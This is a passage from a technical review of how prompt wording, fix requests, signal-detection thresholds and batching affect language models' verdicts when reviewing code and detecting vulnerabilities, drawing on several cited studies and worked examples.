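Research on security flaws has found similar results. In *Beyond True or False*, Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that 30.3% of correct verdicts rested on invented or causally wrong reasoning. *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (2026) reports that such errors are as common when the verdict is correct as when it is wrong. It addresses this by having the model fill in fixed fields, such as the pointers it tracked and the memory operations it found, which a program can then check against the code.

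A model's explanation sometimes contradicts its verdict. Jin and Chen found 61 such cases for GPT-4o, and in 93% of them it rejected code that it described as correct in its explanation. Gemini 2.0 Flash mostly did the opposite, accepting code while listing defects in it. A parser that reads only the verdict line would miss both kinds of contradiction.

### Does asking for a fix presuppose a defect?

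Asking a model to fix a function implies that the function is broken. Jin and Chen argue that a request to justify and repair code leads a model to assume a defect and then find one. Some prompts state the assumption outright. For each function, the prompt in *An Empirical Evaluation of Locally Deployed LLMs for Bug Detection in Python* (2026) includes the sentence "It contains a bug." This was meant to stop models from simply answering that there was no bug, but such a prompt cannot be used to measure false alarms.

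The results partly support this explanation. In the two overcorrection studies, models rejected correct code more often with the full prompt than with the prompt with reasons in 21 of 24 combinations of model and task set. All three exceptions involved Llama 3.1 8B. The full prompt in the 2026 study asked for the verdict before the fix, so the difficulty of writing a fix cannot explain the extra rejections.

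But neither study isolates the effect of requesting a fix. For GPT-4o and Llama, most of the increase was already present when the prompt requested only reasons. The 2026 study's full prompt also requested reasons differently. The simpler prompt required an explanation of why the code did or did not meet the requirement, while the full prompt required one only after a "no". Answering "yes" therefore left two of the full prompt's three steps empty, which may itself have encouraged a "no".

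Some of the differences are also no larger than the variation between runs. When Jin and Chen later repeated the full prompt, Gemini's rejection rate on HumanEval fell from 34.1% to 25.0%, slightly below its rate with the verdict-only prompt, and Claude's rose from 36.0% to 46.0%. A cleaner test would ask for an explanation after either answer and add or remove only the request for a fix, keeping the rest of the prompt the same. It would repeat this comparison with several wordings and run each prompt more than once.

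Telling a model that it may report no bugs doesn't by itself stop it from breaking correct code. Wang-Lin, Isopoussu and Mahon (2026), in *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It*, had two small models repeatedly repair C++ programs. One prompt said that a program might have no bugs and told the model to write "None" if so. With that prompt, in runs that began with correct programs, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite still broke 29% of the correct versions it received and repaired only 6% of the incorrect ones. The models never saw the problem the programs were meant to solve, so they had to guess what counted as a bug.

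Wang-Lin and colleagues also found a pattern of internal activity in Qwen2.5-7B that separated programs it confidently classified as buggy from those it confidently classified as correct. When they shifted the model's activity away from "buggy", it stopped editing code, even when the bugs were real. False repairs may therefore occur because the model internally classifies the code as buggy. Every repair prompt asked for a fix, so the experiment cannot show that the request caused that classification.

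### Listing the requirements before checking the code

Jin and Chen tried two alternatives in 2025 that drop the fix and separate understanding the task from judging the code. One has the model list everything the code must do, then mark each item as satisfied or not before giving a verdict. The other has it summarize what the code should do, describe what the code actually does, and compare the two. The table shows the percentage of correct solutions accepted:

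| Model and task set | Verdict only | List, then check | Describe, then compare |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, HumanEval | 52.4 | 72.0 | 85.4 |
| GPT-4o, MBPP | 63.7 | 48.3 | 68.9 |
| GPT-4o, QuixBugs | 62.5 | 70.0 | 90.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, HumanEval | 59.1 | 67.7 | 73.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, MBPP | 66.5 | 69.1 | 62.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, QuixBugs | 72.5 | 82.5 | 85.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, HumanEval | 78.0 | 82.9 | 78.0 |
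| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, MBPP | 56.9 | 66.1 | 62.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, QuixBugs | 80.0 | 77.5 | 82.5 |

Each alternative beat the verdict-only prompt in seven of nine cases. Both require far more writing than the full prompt does, so length alone cannot explain why the full prompt did worse. But the test contained only correct code, so a prompt that made the model accept everything would have scored 100%. The 2026 study included buggy code but not these two prompts, so their effect on missed bugs is unknown.

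In the 2026 study, Jin and Chen instead used the models' proposed fixes to check their verdicts. When a model rejected a program and supplied a fix, they ran both versions on the same tests. They changed the verdict to "correct" if both versions passed and gave the same outputs, or if only the original passed. They kept the rejection if only the fixed version passed. The average rejection rate for correct code fell from 55% to 16% on HumanEval and from 69% to 29% on MBPP, while the acceptance rate for buggy code rose by at most 2.5 percentage points for any model.

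These gains depend on the benchmarks' own tests, which the correct solutions pass by design. A team with tests that good would have less need for the model's verdict. The method should still help where tests are partial, if someone adds an input that checks for the alleged fault.

### Which form to use

For screening, a good prompt asks for a verdict in fixed words on its own line, then a list of suspected flaws with a short reason for each. It doesn't request a fix, or at least makes the fix optional. The audit prompt in *PROBE* (2026) allows an empty list of findings and a blank suggested fix. If the model has no hidden reasoning, a version with the reasons first and a generous output limit is worth testing. Code without a verdict should go to another tool or a person and never be counted as safe.

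Each finding should be confirmed separately, in a new conversation. The model first lists what the code must guarantee, then checks each item, and gives its verdict last. For `read_records`, one guarantee is that the reserved memory can hold `count` records. If the model answers "no", it should also give the faulty line and an input that triggers the failure, so that a tester can run it.

The request for a fix should come after the defect is confirmed. Even then, the model may change too much. *When Models Edit Too Much* (2026) describes a bug that needed a one-line change, but GPT-5.4 added 60 lines. Agents that review and repair their own work can also make it worse. In *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?* (2026), adding a review-and-repair step to a prompt that already told the agent to look for further problems lowered the share of tasks solved from 83% to 70% for GPT-5.6 Sol and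 from 75% to 65% for Claude Opus 5. The repaired function therefore needs to pass both the test that exposed the flaw and the tests that the original passed.

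## Telling better detection from a greater readiness to say "vulnerable"

A new prompt can raise a model's recall either by helping it tell flawed code from sound code or by making it more likely to answer "vulnerable" about any code. Neither recall nor F1 can distinguish these two effects, but signal detection theory has a separate measure for each.

### Suspicion and the threshold

Signal detection theory treats a verdict as having two steps. The model forms some degree of suspicion about a function, then answers "vulnerable" if the suspicion exceeds a threshold. *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives* (Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues, 2015) illustrates this with faces. We may judge whether someone is angry by how much they scowl, but people also scowl when they concentrate. Angry people scowl more on average, but their range overlaps with that of calm people, so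 any threshold misses some angry people and labels some calm people angry.

Code has the same overlap. `read_records` looks ordinary and may arouse less suspicion than a sound function full of pointer arithmetic. On a graph, the suspicion scores of flawed and sound functions would form two overlapping bell curves. The distance between their peaks is the model's discrimination, written d' ("d-prime") and measured in standard deviations. The threshold, c, is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between the peaks. For an invented model whose peaks are one standard deviation apart, three thresholds give these rates:

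| Threshold c | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| +0.5 (reluctant to say "vulnerable") | 50% | 16% |
| 0 | 69% | 31% |
| −0.5 (ready to say "vulnerable") | 84% | 50% |

Recall differs by 34 points between the first and last rows, but the model distinguishes vulnerable from non-vulnerable code equally well in all three rows.

Nobody sees the suspicion scores, so researchers work backwards from the two rates:

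d' = z(recall) − z(false positive rate)

c = −[z(recall) + z(false positive rate)] / 2

For a given share, the function z gives the point on a standard bell curve that has that share of the area to its left. The point is measured in standard deviations from the middle, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. In the last row of the table, d' is 1 − 0 = 1 and c is −(1 + 0)/2 = −0.5.

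A d' of 0 means the model does no better than guessing. With the threshold in the middle, a d' of 1 gives 69% correct verdicts on a balanced set, and a d' of 2 gives 84%. The hypothetical model in the first section, with 70% recall and a 40% false positive rate, has a d' of 0.78 and a c of −0.14.

### CodeLlama under two templates

When Camarato and colleagues replaced the plain template with the adaptive one, CodeLlama's recall fell from 0.865 to 0.279, while precision stayed at 0.492. Their published counts are enough to work out both measures:

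| | Plain template | Adaptive template |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed samples flagged | 2,626 of 3,037 | 848 of 3,037 |
| Repaired samples flagged | 2,711 of 3,037 | 874 of 3,038 |
| Recall | 86.5% | 27.9% |
| False positive rate | 89.3% | 28.8% |
| z(recall) | 1.10 | −0.59 |
| z(false positive rate) | 1.24 | −0.56 |
| d' | −0.14 | −0.03 |
| c | −1.17 | +0.57 |

The threshold moved by more than 1.7 standard deviations, but discrimination stayed close to zero. With both templates, CodeLlama flagged slightly more repaired samples than flawed ones. Camarato and colleagues therefore describe the prompt as a hidden decision threshold.

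Many papers publish only recall and precision, but the false positive rate can be calculated from them. If half the samples are flawed, it is recall × (1 − precision) / precision, which for the plain template is 0.865 × 0.508 / 0.492, or 0.893. On an unbalanced set, the result must also be multiplied by the ratio of flawed to sound samples.

In the table, a reply without a verdict counts as "not flagged". CodeLlama gave no verdict on 5.5% of samples with the plain template and 4.5% with the adaptive one. Without those samples, d' is −0.19 for the plain template and −0.03 for the adaptive one, and c is −1.48 and +0.53 respectively, so the conclusion is the same.

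Wrong labels pull d' towards zero. If a model flags 80% of truly flawed functions and 20% of sound ones, its d' is 1.7. If half of the functions labelled "vulnerable" are really sound, the model's measured recall drops to 50% and its measured d' to 0.8. These models may therefore discriminate better than their measured d' indicates, although label errors would have to be extreme to hide a good detector completely.

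The formulas also assume that the two bell curves are equally wide. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, tested this on three small models that answered factual questions, using the probability each model gave its own answer as the score. The curves for correct answers were wider than those for incorrect ones in all 42 conditions. Unequal widths can make d' change when only the threshold has moved. If the scores of sound functions have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and those of flawed functions have an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 1.67, a cut-off at 1.5 gives a d' of 1.2 and a cut-off at 0 gives 0.6. A change of a few tenths in d' is therefore weak evidence that detection has changed when c has moved a long way.

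Across the 25 combinations of model and template, d' ranges from about −0.14 to +0.29. Gemma had the highest value when given labelled examples, flagging 192 flawed samples and 105 repaired ones. That difference is too large to be chance, so the examples probably helped a little, but Gemma still missed 94% of the flaws.

### False alarms rise with recall

*Words Speak Louder Than Code* offers a broader test with newer models, keeping the code fixed and varying the cues around it. For each of 48 combinations of model, cue and version, the researchers compared the reassuring form with the alarming one and measured the change in recall and false positive rate on the C and C++ functions. If the alarming form improved detection, recall would rise while the false positive rate stayed level or fell.

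Recall and false positives rose together. A straight line fitted to the 48 points has a slope of 0.994, so on average a ten-point rise in recall came with a rise of about ten points in false positives. The correlation was 0.965, where 1 means that all the points lie on a rising line. When the researchers repeated the test on fewer functions at temperature zero, the slope was 1.059.

The largest shift was in LLaMA 3.3, when the author changed from the established contributor to the newcomer. Its recall rose from 39% to 85%, but its false positive rate also rose, from 35% to 80%. Its threshold fell from +0.32 to −0.94, while d' rose only from 0.11 to 0.21.

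The 48 points come from eight models and the same functions, so they are not fully independent. Each sound function is the repaired version of a flawed one, so a model that overlooks the repair will treat the two alike, which pushes the slope towards 1. The slope could be different on sound code that looks nothing like the flawed code.

The researchers also checked whether either form of a cue raised recall more than false positives, compared with the neutral prompt. Only 14 of the 48 combinations did, all with open models, and none of the 18 with Claude, GPT or Gemini did. The best result came from Qwen3 Coder when the prompt said that an analysis had marked the code VULNERABLE. Recall rose by 9.3 points and false positives by 5.8, which raised d' from 0.03 to 0.12, but this change could be due to chance.

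This count is biased against models that already flag most code. With the neutral prompt, Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged 92% of the flawed functions and 80% of the sound ones, so most of the remaining functions were sound. Naming a junior developer as the author raised recall by 5 points and false positives by 9, which counts as a failure. But d' was about 0.55 before and 0.66 after, so Gemini had lowered its threshold for answering "vulnerable", with no sign that it had become worse at telling flawed functions from sound ones.

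A similar pattern appears outside code. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) tested models that must refuse unsafe requests and answer safe ones, and its title states the result. In *Represented but misread* (2026), attempts to bias models' judgements of texts also mainly moved the threshold, but d' changed enough that the researchers compared models only on identical prompts.

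The threshold can also reflect a bias toward a particular answer word. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) measured how readily models act, for instance by using a tool, and added reversed questions such as "Is using the tool a mistake?" Four of the 16 models tested this way had seemed cautious mostly because they favored one answer word. The other 12 remained cautious after correction for this bias. A low c on "Is this code vulnerable?" may likewise reflect a habit of saying "yes", which the inverted question from the earlier section can reveal.

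Models with good discrimination can shift their thresholds too. In Jin and Chen's 2026 test, GPT-4o rejected far more correct HumanEval programs when it had to supply reasons and a fix as well as a verdict. It also caught every buggy program with that longer prompt, which requires a correction because z(100%) is infinite. *Mistaking imagination for reality*, a study of human perception, adds half a count in such cases. A common variant adds half a count to every cell. With that variant, GPT-4o's c moves from −0.6 with the short prompt to −1.7 with the long one, and its d' falls from 2.6 to 2.1. The threshold shift is much clearer than the fall in d', which is uncertain because a single missed program with the long prompt would have lowered the 2.1 to about 1.8.

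### Does the model name the real flaw?

The rates don't show why a model flagged a function. If a new prompt has improved detection, the model's explanations for its new "vulnerable" verdicts should describe the actual flaws.

GPT 5.2 flagged nine functions only for the principal security engineer. The researchers judged its explanations correct for two of them, partly correct for two and clearly wrong for five, but ordinary scoring counts all nine as additional flaws found.

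One of the wrong explanations is about the function with the missing check for duplicate names. The function reads attribute definitions from a saved machine-learning model and contains an assertion that stops the program if two names are the same. A correct explanation would mention the duplicate names or the assertion.

GPT 5.2 gave three explanations for this function, and none of them did:

| Author named in the prompt | Verdict | Explanation |
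|---|---|---|
| None | Safe | "Uses pointers to stable elements; logic safe" |
| Junior developer | Safe | "No obvious memory-safety or injection issues" |
| Principal security engineer | Vulnerable | "Stores pointers to loop variable; potential dangling pointer" |

The first and third explanations contradict each other about the same pointers, and the first is right. The new verdict matches the label only by luck. A repair that rejects duplicate names would leave those pointers unchanged, so the same complaint would also produce a false alarm on the repaired function. Invented flaws like this can raise recall and false positives together.

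Nine cases from one model are too few to estimate how often this happens, but the check is easy to repeat. A reviewer only has to read the flawed functions whose verdicts changed and compare each explanation with the known fix.

### When a lower threshold is worth having

A threshold shift can still be useful, because missed flaws and false alarms rarely do equal harm. Camarato and colleagues point out that a missed flaw may reach users, while a false alarm only takes up a reviewer's time. They recommend prioritizing recall and effective F1 over precision.

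Suppose a team has 10,000 functions, of which 200 are flawed, and counts the cost of checking one false alarm as 1. The table compares the invented model with a d' of 1 at two thresholds, CodeLlama at the rates above, and two policies that need no model:

| Policy | Missed flaws | False alarms | Total cost if a miss costs 20 | Total cost if a miss costs 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag nothing | 200 | 0 | 4,000 | 20,000 |
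| Invented model, c = +0.5 | 100 | 1,555 | 3,555 | 11,555 |
| Invented model, c = −0.5 | 32 | 4,900 | 5,540 | 8,100 |
| CodeLlama, adaptive template | 144 | 2,819 | 5,699 | 17,219 |
| CodeLlama, plain template | 27 | 8,748 | 9,288 | 11,448 |
| Flag everything | 0 | 9,800 | 9,800 | 9,800 |

For the invented model, the reluctant prompt gives a lower total penalty when each miss counts as 20, and the ready prompt does when each miss counts as 100. The two are equal when a miss counts about 49 times as much as a false alarm. CodeLlama never beats the better of the two policies that use no model, and no threshold could make it do so, because its d' is zero or below. Yet CodeLlama with the plain template had the highest effective F1 of all 25 combinations, so effective F1 is a poor guide to choosing a prompt.

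In general, lowering the threshold pays if a miss costs more, relative to a false alarm, than

(rise in false positive rate / rise in recall) × (sound functions / flawed functions).

With cues like those in *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, the first fraction is about one. On code with the same mix as PrimeVul, the second is about 33. If a false alarm takes 15 minutes to dismiss, 33 of them take about eight hours, and many security flaws cost far more than a day's work. But when d' is near zero, the extra functions flagged are no more likely to be flawed than functions picked at random, so the team would gain only from reviewing more code, not from the model's selection.

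The best threshold also has a formula, which *Atomoxetine modulates the relationship between perceptual abilities and response bias*, an experiment with monkeys, applies to rewards and penalties. If correct verdicts cost nothing, it becomes:

best c = ln[(sound functions / flawed functions) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)] / d'

For the invented model and a miss that costs 100, this is ln(49 / 100) / 1, or −0.71. If a miss costs 20, the value rises to +0.90. A user cannot set c directly, but can measure it for several prompts and choose the prompt that comes closest.

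These calculations assume that a reviewer who opens a flagged function will find its real flaw. A reviewer who looks only for the dangling pointer in the example above will find nothing wrong with the pointers and may approve the function. The flaw then gets through even though the model labelled the function "vulnerable", so the table understates the harm from missed flaws.

### Changes that do improve discrimination

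Some prompt changes also improve detection, rather than only moving the threshold for saying "vulnerable", usually because they give the model less code to search or more information. In Semgrep's test, several models could explain flaws they had missed when they were given only the flawed function instead of the whole file. A greater readiness to say "vulnerable" would not by itself let a model correctly explain how a flaw works. However, Semgrep tested no repaired functions, so nobody can calculate d' from its results.

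Li and colleagues tested both versions. With isolated functions and ordinary scoring, most of their models were 50–55% accurate, which corresponds to a d' of about 0.25 or less if the threshold is near the middle. With the added context, DeepSeek-R1 had an accuracy of 67% and a precision close to 0.8. On balanced pairs, those two figures imply a recall of about 45% and a false positive rate of about 11%, and therefore a d' of about 1.1.

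Part of that difference comes from the scoring. A correct verdict on flawed code counted only if the explanation included the real cause, which lowers recall. When the model flagged repaired code, this counted against it only if it said the original flaw was still there. If it raised a different concern, the researchers told it to disregard that and look again, up to four times. This lowers the false positive rate without improving the first answer. The added context probably helped too, but the size of its effect is unclear.

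The remaining errors suggest that the models can identify repairs. Li and colleagues read 37 false alarms on repaired code where DeepSeek-R1 and its sibling DeepSeek-V3 had disagreed. In 29 of them, the model's answer mentioned the repair but wrongly called it insufficient. The other eight answers ignored the repair. Prompting the model for an input that gets past the new check would address the more common error, although Li and colleagues did not test this.

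More work before the verdict can also improve detection. In Shen and colleagues' experiment with Django changes, Opus 5.5's results give a d' of about 1.1 at low effort and 1.7 at high effort. These estimates are uncertain because the model rejected correct code only twice at each setting. Some of the gain may come from new evidence, since the model could run tests.

In one experiment, Li and colleagues made a 14-billion-parameter model reason for longer without new evidence by adding the word "Wait" whenever it was about to stop. Accuracy rose at first, then fell below its starting point. Precision changed little, but recall dropped steadily because the model rejected flaws it had already found.

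## Putting many similar pieces of code in one prompt

A team with 2,000 functions to review can send each one in its own prompt, or put 25 in a prompt and ask for 25 verdicts. Batching costs less because the instructions are sent once per 25 functions. *Judged in Company* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) cites a text-annotation study in which batches of 25 to 100 items cut token costs by more than 80% and lowered accuracy by less than two points. But a function may get a different verdict in a batch than it would alone.

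### How one function affects the verdict on another

Suppose `read_records` is the twelfth of 25 functions in a prompt. The model reads all 25 before it writes anything. It then writes its verdicts in order, and each one becomes part of the text it continues. When it gets to `read_records`, that text includes all 25 functions and its verdicts on the first 11. Its verdict on `read_records` can therefore be influenced by the code of the other functions and by the verdicts it has already written.

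Verdicts are separable if each item gets the same verdict whatever else is in the prompt and wherever the item appears. With separable verdicts, `read_records` would get the same answer whether it came third among hash functions or twentieth among file parsers. Nothing in the way these models generate text guarantees this. Telling the model to judge each item on its own doesn't guarantee it either, since two of Xie and Alanwar's three prompts included that instruction and the verdicts still changed.

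The verdict on `read_records` should depend on related code, such as a helper function that checks `count` before calling it. Zibaeirad found that larger pieces of code, with several functions or files, often improved detection, though not for every model. Batching is a problem because unrelated functions also affect the verdict.

### Assimilation and contrast

Neighbouring items can push a verdict in either direction. With assimilation, verdicts drift towards the earlier ones, so after ten verdicts of "vulnerable" the model is more likely to write an eleventh. With the contrast effect, the model rates an item relative to its neighbours, so it may rate a subtle overflow as harmless after ten glaring ones.

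Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *AI Can Be Cognitively Biased*, found a contrast effect when models rated how well documents answered a search query. Each batch began with four or eight documents that were either excellent or irrelevant, followed by fairly relevant documents that were the same in both cases. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the smaller Llama 2 scored the later documents lower after excellent ones than after irrelevant ones. The larger Llama 2 did so only in the shortest batches, and in the longest its scores shifted slightly the other way. All four models are old, and the task did not involve code.

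*AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) tested how earlier answers in a conversation affect later ones on three tasks, including code review. Twelve models answered "Is this code production-ready?" about 21 pieces of code, first in a new conversation and then after 5 to 50 similar questions whose answers were mostly "yes", mostly "no" or evenly mixed. A model's most common answer over ten runs changed in 29.3% of the code comparisons, compared with 15.3% across all three tasks. Five earlier answers had about as much effect as fifty. Outside raters often disagreed about how clear-cut the code items were, so many of these items were probably borderline.

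Temkit describes the overall drift as towards "no", but by its own definition of the score, all three kinds of history moved the average answer towards "yes". A separate test of word probabilities in two small models also found "yes" more likely after either one-sided history. The flip rates are the safer result because they don't depend on the direction of the drift. They show that earlier answers affect later ones, but they don't establish assimilation, which would have produced more "no" answers after a history of "no".

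### The same items in different batches

In October 2026, Xie and Alanwar published the most detailed test of separability. They had models judge whether social-media comments were harmful, whether short answers to science questions were correct, and how many stars a customer had given in a review. None of the tasks involved code. Each task had 2,000 items, and the models judged every item both alone and in batches of 25. The items were randomly divided into batches three times.

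Any small edit to a prompt changes some decisions, so the researchers also renamed the item labels, reworded the instruction and reran the same prompts one at a time. The table shows the percentage of decisions that changed for the five smaller models (four to nine billion parameters). The "Small edit" figure is the largest percentage from those three comparisons.

| Model | Harm: new batch | Harm: small edit | Grading: new batch | Grading: small edit | Stars: new batch | Stars: small edit |
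|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 13.3 | 4.6 | 12.9 | 4.7 | 3.9 | 2.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 15.5 | 6.2 | 11.7 | 4.6 | 3.6 | 1.7 |
| Gemma-4 | 13.0 | 4.4 | 10.7 | 4.2 | 2.9 | 1.4 |
| Granite | 15.7 | 5.9 | 21.7 | 8.4 | 3.5 | 2.1 |
| GLM-4 | 16.2 | 6.5 | 15.6 | 8.0 | 2.9 | 1.3 |

A new batch changed 11–22% of decisions on the harm and grading tasks. Star ratings were much more stable, probably because they are easy to judge from the text. Four larger models, with 14 to 32 billion parameters, did only the harm and grading tasks, and 6–15% of their decisions changed.

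For example, Qwen3-4B marked one correct student answer as correct when it graded the answer alone, partly correct in two batches and correct in a third. The model gave each verdict a probability of at least 85%, so its confidence did not indicate which verdicts were wrong.

The problem hardly showed in overall accuracy, which Xie and Alanwar measured with AUROC, roughly the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen harmful comment above a randomly chosen harmless one. For the five smaller models, batching changed AUROC by between −0.033 and +0.010 on harm and grading. For the larger models, it even raised AUROC on harm by 0.011 to 0.057.

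Accuracy can stay the same even when verdicts change, because new errors can replace old ones. Suppose a model misjudges 25 of 100 functions in one set of batches, and 25 different ones when the same 100 functions are batched another way. Its accuracy is 75% both times, but 50 verdicts have changed.

### Order, position and neighbours

A new batch changes an item's neighbours, their order and the item's own position at once. Xie and Alanwar separated the effects of these changes by making only some of them. The table gives the average percentage of decisions that changed on harm and grading for the five smaller models.

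| What changed | Decisions changed |
|---|---|
| Only the order of the neighbours | 10.8 |
| The order of the whole batch, including the item's position | 13.6 |
| The neighbours and their order, but not the item's position | 13.1 |
| Everything | 14.8 |

Shuffling the same neighbours around an item changed the model's decision on that item about one time in nine. The effect was weakest for the first item in a batch, where 4.0% of decisions changed, compared with roughly 10–12% at the other positions tested. This fits the idea that earlier verdicts influence later ones, because the model writes the first verdict before any others.

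The researchers tested that idea directly by stopping the model just before it wrote a verdict and editing what came before. Both the earlier verdicts and the neighbours' texts affected its decisions. Replacing the earlier verdicts with those from another batch, while keeping the neighbours' texts, changed 7–23% of decisions. Replacing the texts while keeping the verdicts changed 9–26%.

Replacing both together changed 9–22% of decisions, less than the sum of the two separate effects. One reason may be that verdicts that don't match their texts disrupt the model's decisions. When the researchers instead inserted the verdicts the model had given when it judged each of the same neighbours alone, only 2–12% of decisions changed.

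### Why small shifts flip many verdicts

A batch can change many verdicts without changing the underlying scores much. Like the previous section, Xie and Alanwar treat a verdict as depending on whether a score passes a threshold. The scores vary mostly because the items differ, and the batch adds some further variation.

If the batch contributes 1% of the variance, its typical effect is a tenth of a standard deviation, because variance is measured in squared units. Only scores close to the threshold can cross it, but there are many of them when half the items lie on each side. With bell-shaped scores, the share of verdicts that differ between two batches is:

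arccos(1 − batch's share of the variance) / π

If the batch accounts for 1% of the variance, this gives a flip rate of 4.5%. At 10%, the flip rate is 14.4%, so ten times the variance causes only about three times as many flips. AUROC falls roughly in proportion to the variance, so it barely changes when the batch's share is small.

### What voting can and cannot fix

One possible remedy is to reorder each batch several times and take the majority verdict for each item. This averages out the effects of order and position, but each item is still batched with the same other items. Xie and Alanwar found that three orderings left 71–76% of the flips between two batches, five left 60–69% and nine left 52–60%. Nine orderings also cost nine times as much as one, which cancels much of the saving from batching.

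Voting over different batches also averages out the effect of neighbouring items, but it doesn't restore the verdicts items get when judged alone. Verdicts from a single batch differed from those solo verdicts on 16.0% of decisions on average, and the majority vote over 15 batches still differed on 12.6%.

In four of the ten combinations of model and task, the majority verdict across 15 batches matched the human label on the disputed items more often than the verdict on each item alone. Judging an item alone still has the advantage that the verdict doesn't depend on an arbitrary choice of other items in the prompt.

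Smaller batches help only a little. With five items per prompt, 9–16% of decisions differed from those made on one item at a time, compared with 12–23% with fifty.

### Do newer models and code behave the same way?

*Class Imbalance and Batch Effects in LLM-Based Screening for Systematic Reviews* (Hida, Ribeiro and Hida, 2026) found similar effects when models chose research papers for five literature reviews. Judging papers in batches of 20 instead of one at a time changed 1.3–14.0% of GPT-5-mini's decisions, depending on the review, and 5.6–26.7% of Llama 3.3 70B's. The researchers did not repeat prompts to measure chance variation, so some of these changes may be noise.

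Llama's results also hint that a model may tend to accept a middling share of each batch, as Hida and colleagues suggest. Batching made Llama accept more papers in the four reviews where fewer than a fifth were relevant, but its acceptance rate fell by 25 points in the one review where about half were relevant. This explanation is a guess, because only one review was balanced, but a model with that tendency would do poorly on a batch in which every function is flawed.

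No known study has put several functions or analyser warnings in one prompt, asked for a separate verdict on each, and compared the answers with those from single prompts. Judging vulnerabilities is probably more like judging harm or grading than like giving star ratings, because many verdicts depend on context or on a subtle check. Grouping code in one prompt is therefore likely to affect the verdicts, but the size of the effect is unknown, particularly for the strongest current models.

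In the closest experiment on code, *Order Matters!* (Rafi, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gave models a failing test and a list of the methods the program had run, varied the list's order, and asked for the ten most suspicious methods. On 501 Java faults, GPT-4o-mini ranked a faulty method first 57.4% of the time when the faulty methods were at the top of the list and 19.4% when they were at the bottom. In Python, the figures were about 33% and 2.6%.

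A user would lose less than these gaps suggest, because nobody can put the faulty method first without knowing which one it is. With the methods in random order, the share for Java was about 21%, close to the result for the worst order. Most of the gap therefore comes from an advantage for methods at the top of the list, whether or not they are faulty.

Rafi and colleagues also gave the model the list in groups, carrying the previous ranking forward each time. With 50 methods per group, the Java scores were 55.5% for the best order and 33.9% for the worst. With ten, they were 43.3% and 42.1%. Smaller groups removed nearly all of the gap, both by raising the worst score and by lowering the best. The models ranked methods against each other, so the experiment doesn't measure how often verdicts would flip if each method were judged separately.

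A flaw's position within one long file also affects whether models find it. Sovrano, Bauer and Bacchelli (2025), in *Large Language Models for In-File Vulnerability Localization*, moved 15 known flaws to different places in files of up to 25,000 characters. They tested six models, the newest of which was GPT-4o, and the models more often missed flaws near the end of long files. When the models pointed to the wrong line, it was usually near the beginning.

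Splitting files into pieces of 500 to 6,500 characters raised recall by an average of 37%. For example, GPT-4o's recall for SQL injection rose from 51% to 65%. The researchers chose the best piece size for each model and flaw type after seeing the results, so the gains are somewhat inflated. Splitting also caused more false alarms, often because the line that made an input safe was in another piece.

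Prompt length alone can also reduce accuracy. In *The Limits of Long-Context Reasoning in Automated Bug Fixing*, Raju, Ji and colleagues (2026) gave models the right files in 64,000-token prompts. Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B fixed 7% of the bugs and GPT-5-nano fixed none, though both are small models. Models may therefore be less accurate on a batch of long functions because of the prompt's length as well as interference between the functions.

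### Repeated examples and agent histories

Labelled examples work much like a batch in which the user has already written the earlier verdicts. According to Temkit, Zhao and colleagues showed in 2021 that models favour the most common label among the examples and also the labels that come last. If a prompt shows five functions marked VULNERABLE and then one marked SAFE, the first bias favours VULNERABLE and the second favours SAFE. Later studies that Temkit cites found these biases in models of different sizes, but also found that using many examples can overcome some of them. Pairing each flawed example with its repaired version balances the labels, and varying the order from pair to pair stops one label from always coming last.

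An agent works through a task in many steps, and its earlier steps act as examples for later ones. Ji (2025), in *Context Engineering for AI Agents*, describes this in Manus, a commercial agent. When Manus reviewed a batch of 20 résumés, it often repeated similar actions because the earlier ones were in its context. Ji recommends small variations in wording, order and format to break the pattern. Ji writes as a practitioner inside the company and gives no measurements of the problem or the remedy.

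Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026) measured the imitation in *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents*. They traced how strongly models draw on each part of the context and found that models rely heavily on their own previous responses. In the same situation, a longer history led to more imitation. Training models to prefer the actions they would choose with a shorter history reduced the imitation and improved results in tests that included eight agent environments. These findings support Ji's description of the problem, but Wan and colleagues did not test the advice to vary the format.

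An agent that randomly varies its format from function to function could change some verdicts for reasons unrelated to the code. In Xie and Alanwar's batches, renaming the item labels alone changed between 1.6% and 6.0% of decisions on harm and grading. If the functions are unrelated, the agent can instead start a new conversation for each one, which removes the history.

### A test for verdicts that are too alike

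If a model's verdicts within a batch become more alike, some batches will contain too many flags and others too few. A team can check for this without knowing which functions are flawed, but it has to assign functions to batches at random, because functions from the same file may really share a flaw.

Suppose a model reviews 2,000 functions in 100 random batches of 20 and flags 30% of them overall. These numbers are invented. The average batch has six flags. If the verdicts in a batch are unrelated, the variance of the number of flags is very nearly:

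20 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 4.2

The standard deviation is then about 2, so most batches should have between four and eight flags. But the team counts the flags in each batch and finds a variance of 12, with several batches near zero and others above ten. The within-batch correlation, r, measures how alike the verdicts in a batch are:

observed variance = expected variance × [1 + (batch size − 1) × r]

r = (12 / 4.2 − 1) / 19 ≈ 0.10

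A correlation of 0.10 sounds small, but it almost triples the variance. The 2,000 verdicts then say as much about the overall flag rate as 700 independent ones would. Other results would have other meanings:

| Observed variance | Within-batch correlation | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.03 | Batches are too evenly mixed, as a quota would make them |
| 4.2 | 0 | No sign that verdicts in a batch are related |
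| 12 | 0.10 | Verdicts in a batch are too alike |
| 84 | 1 | Every batch is all "vulnerable" or all "safe" |

The result is more reliable with more batches. With 100 batches, chance alone would usually put the variance between about 3 and 5.5, so a variance of 12 is clear evidence of more than chance. With ten batches, even a variance of 6 could easily be due to chance.

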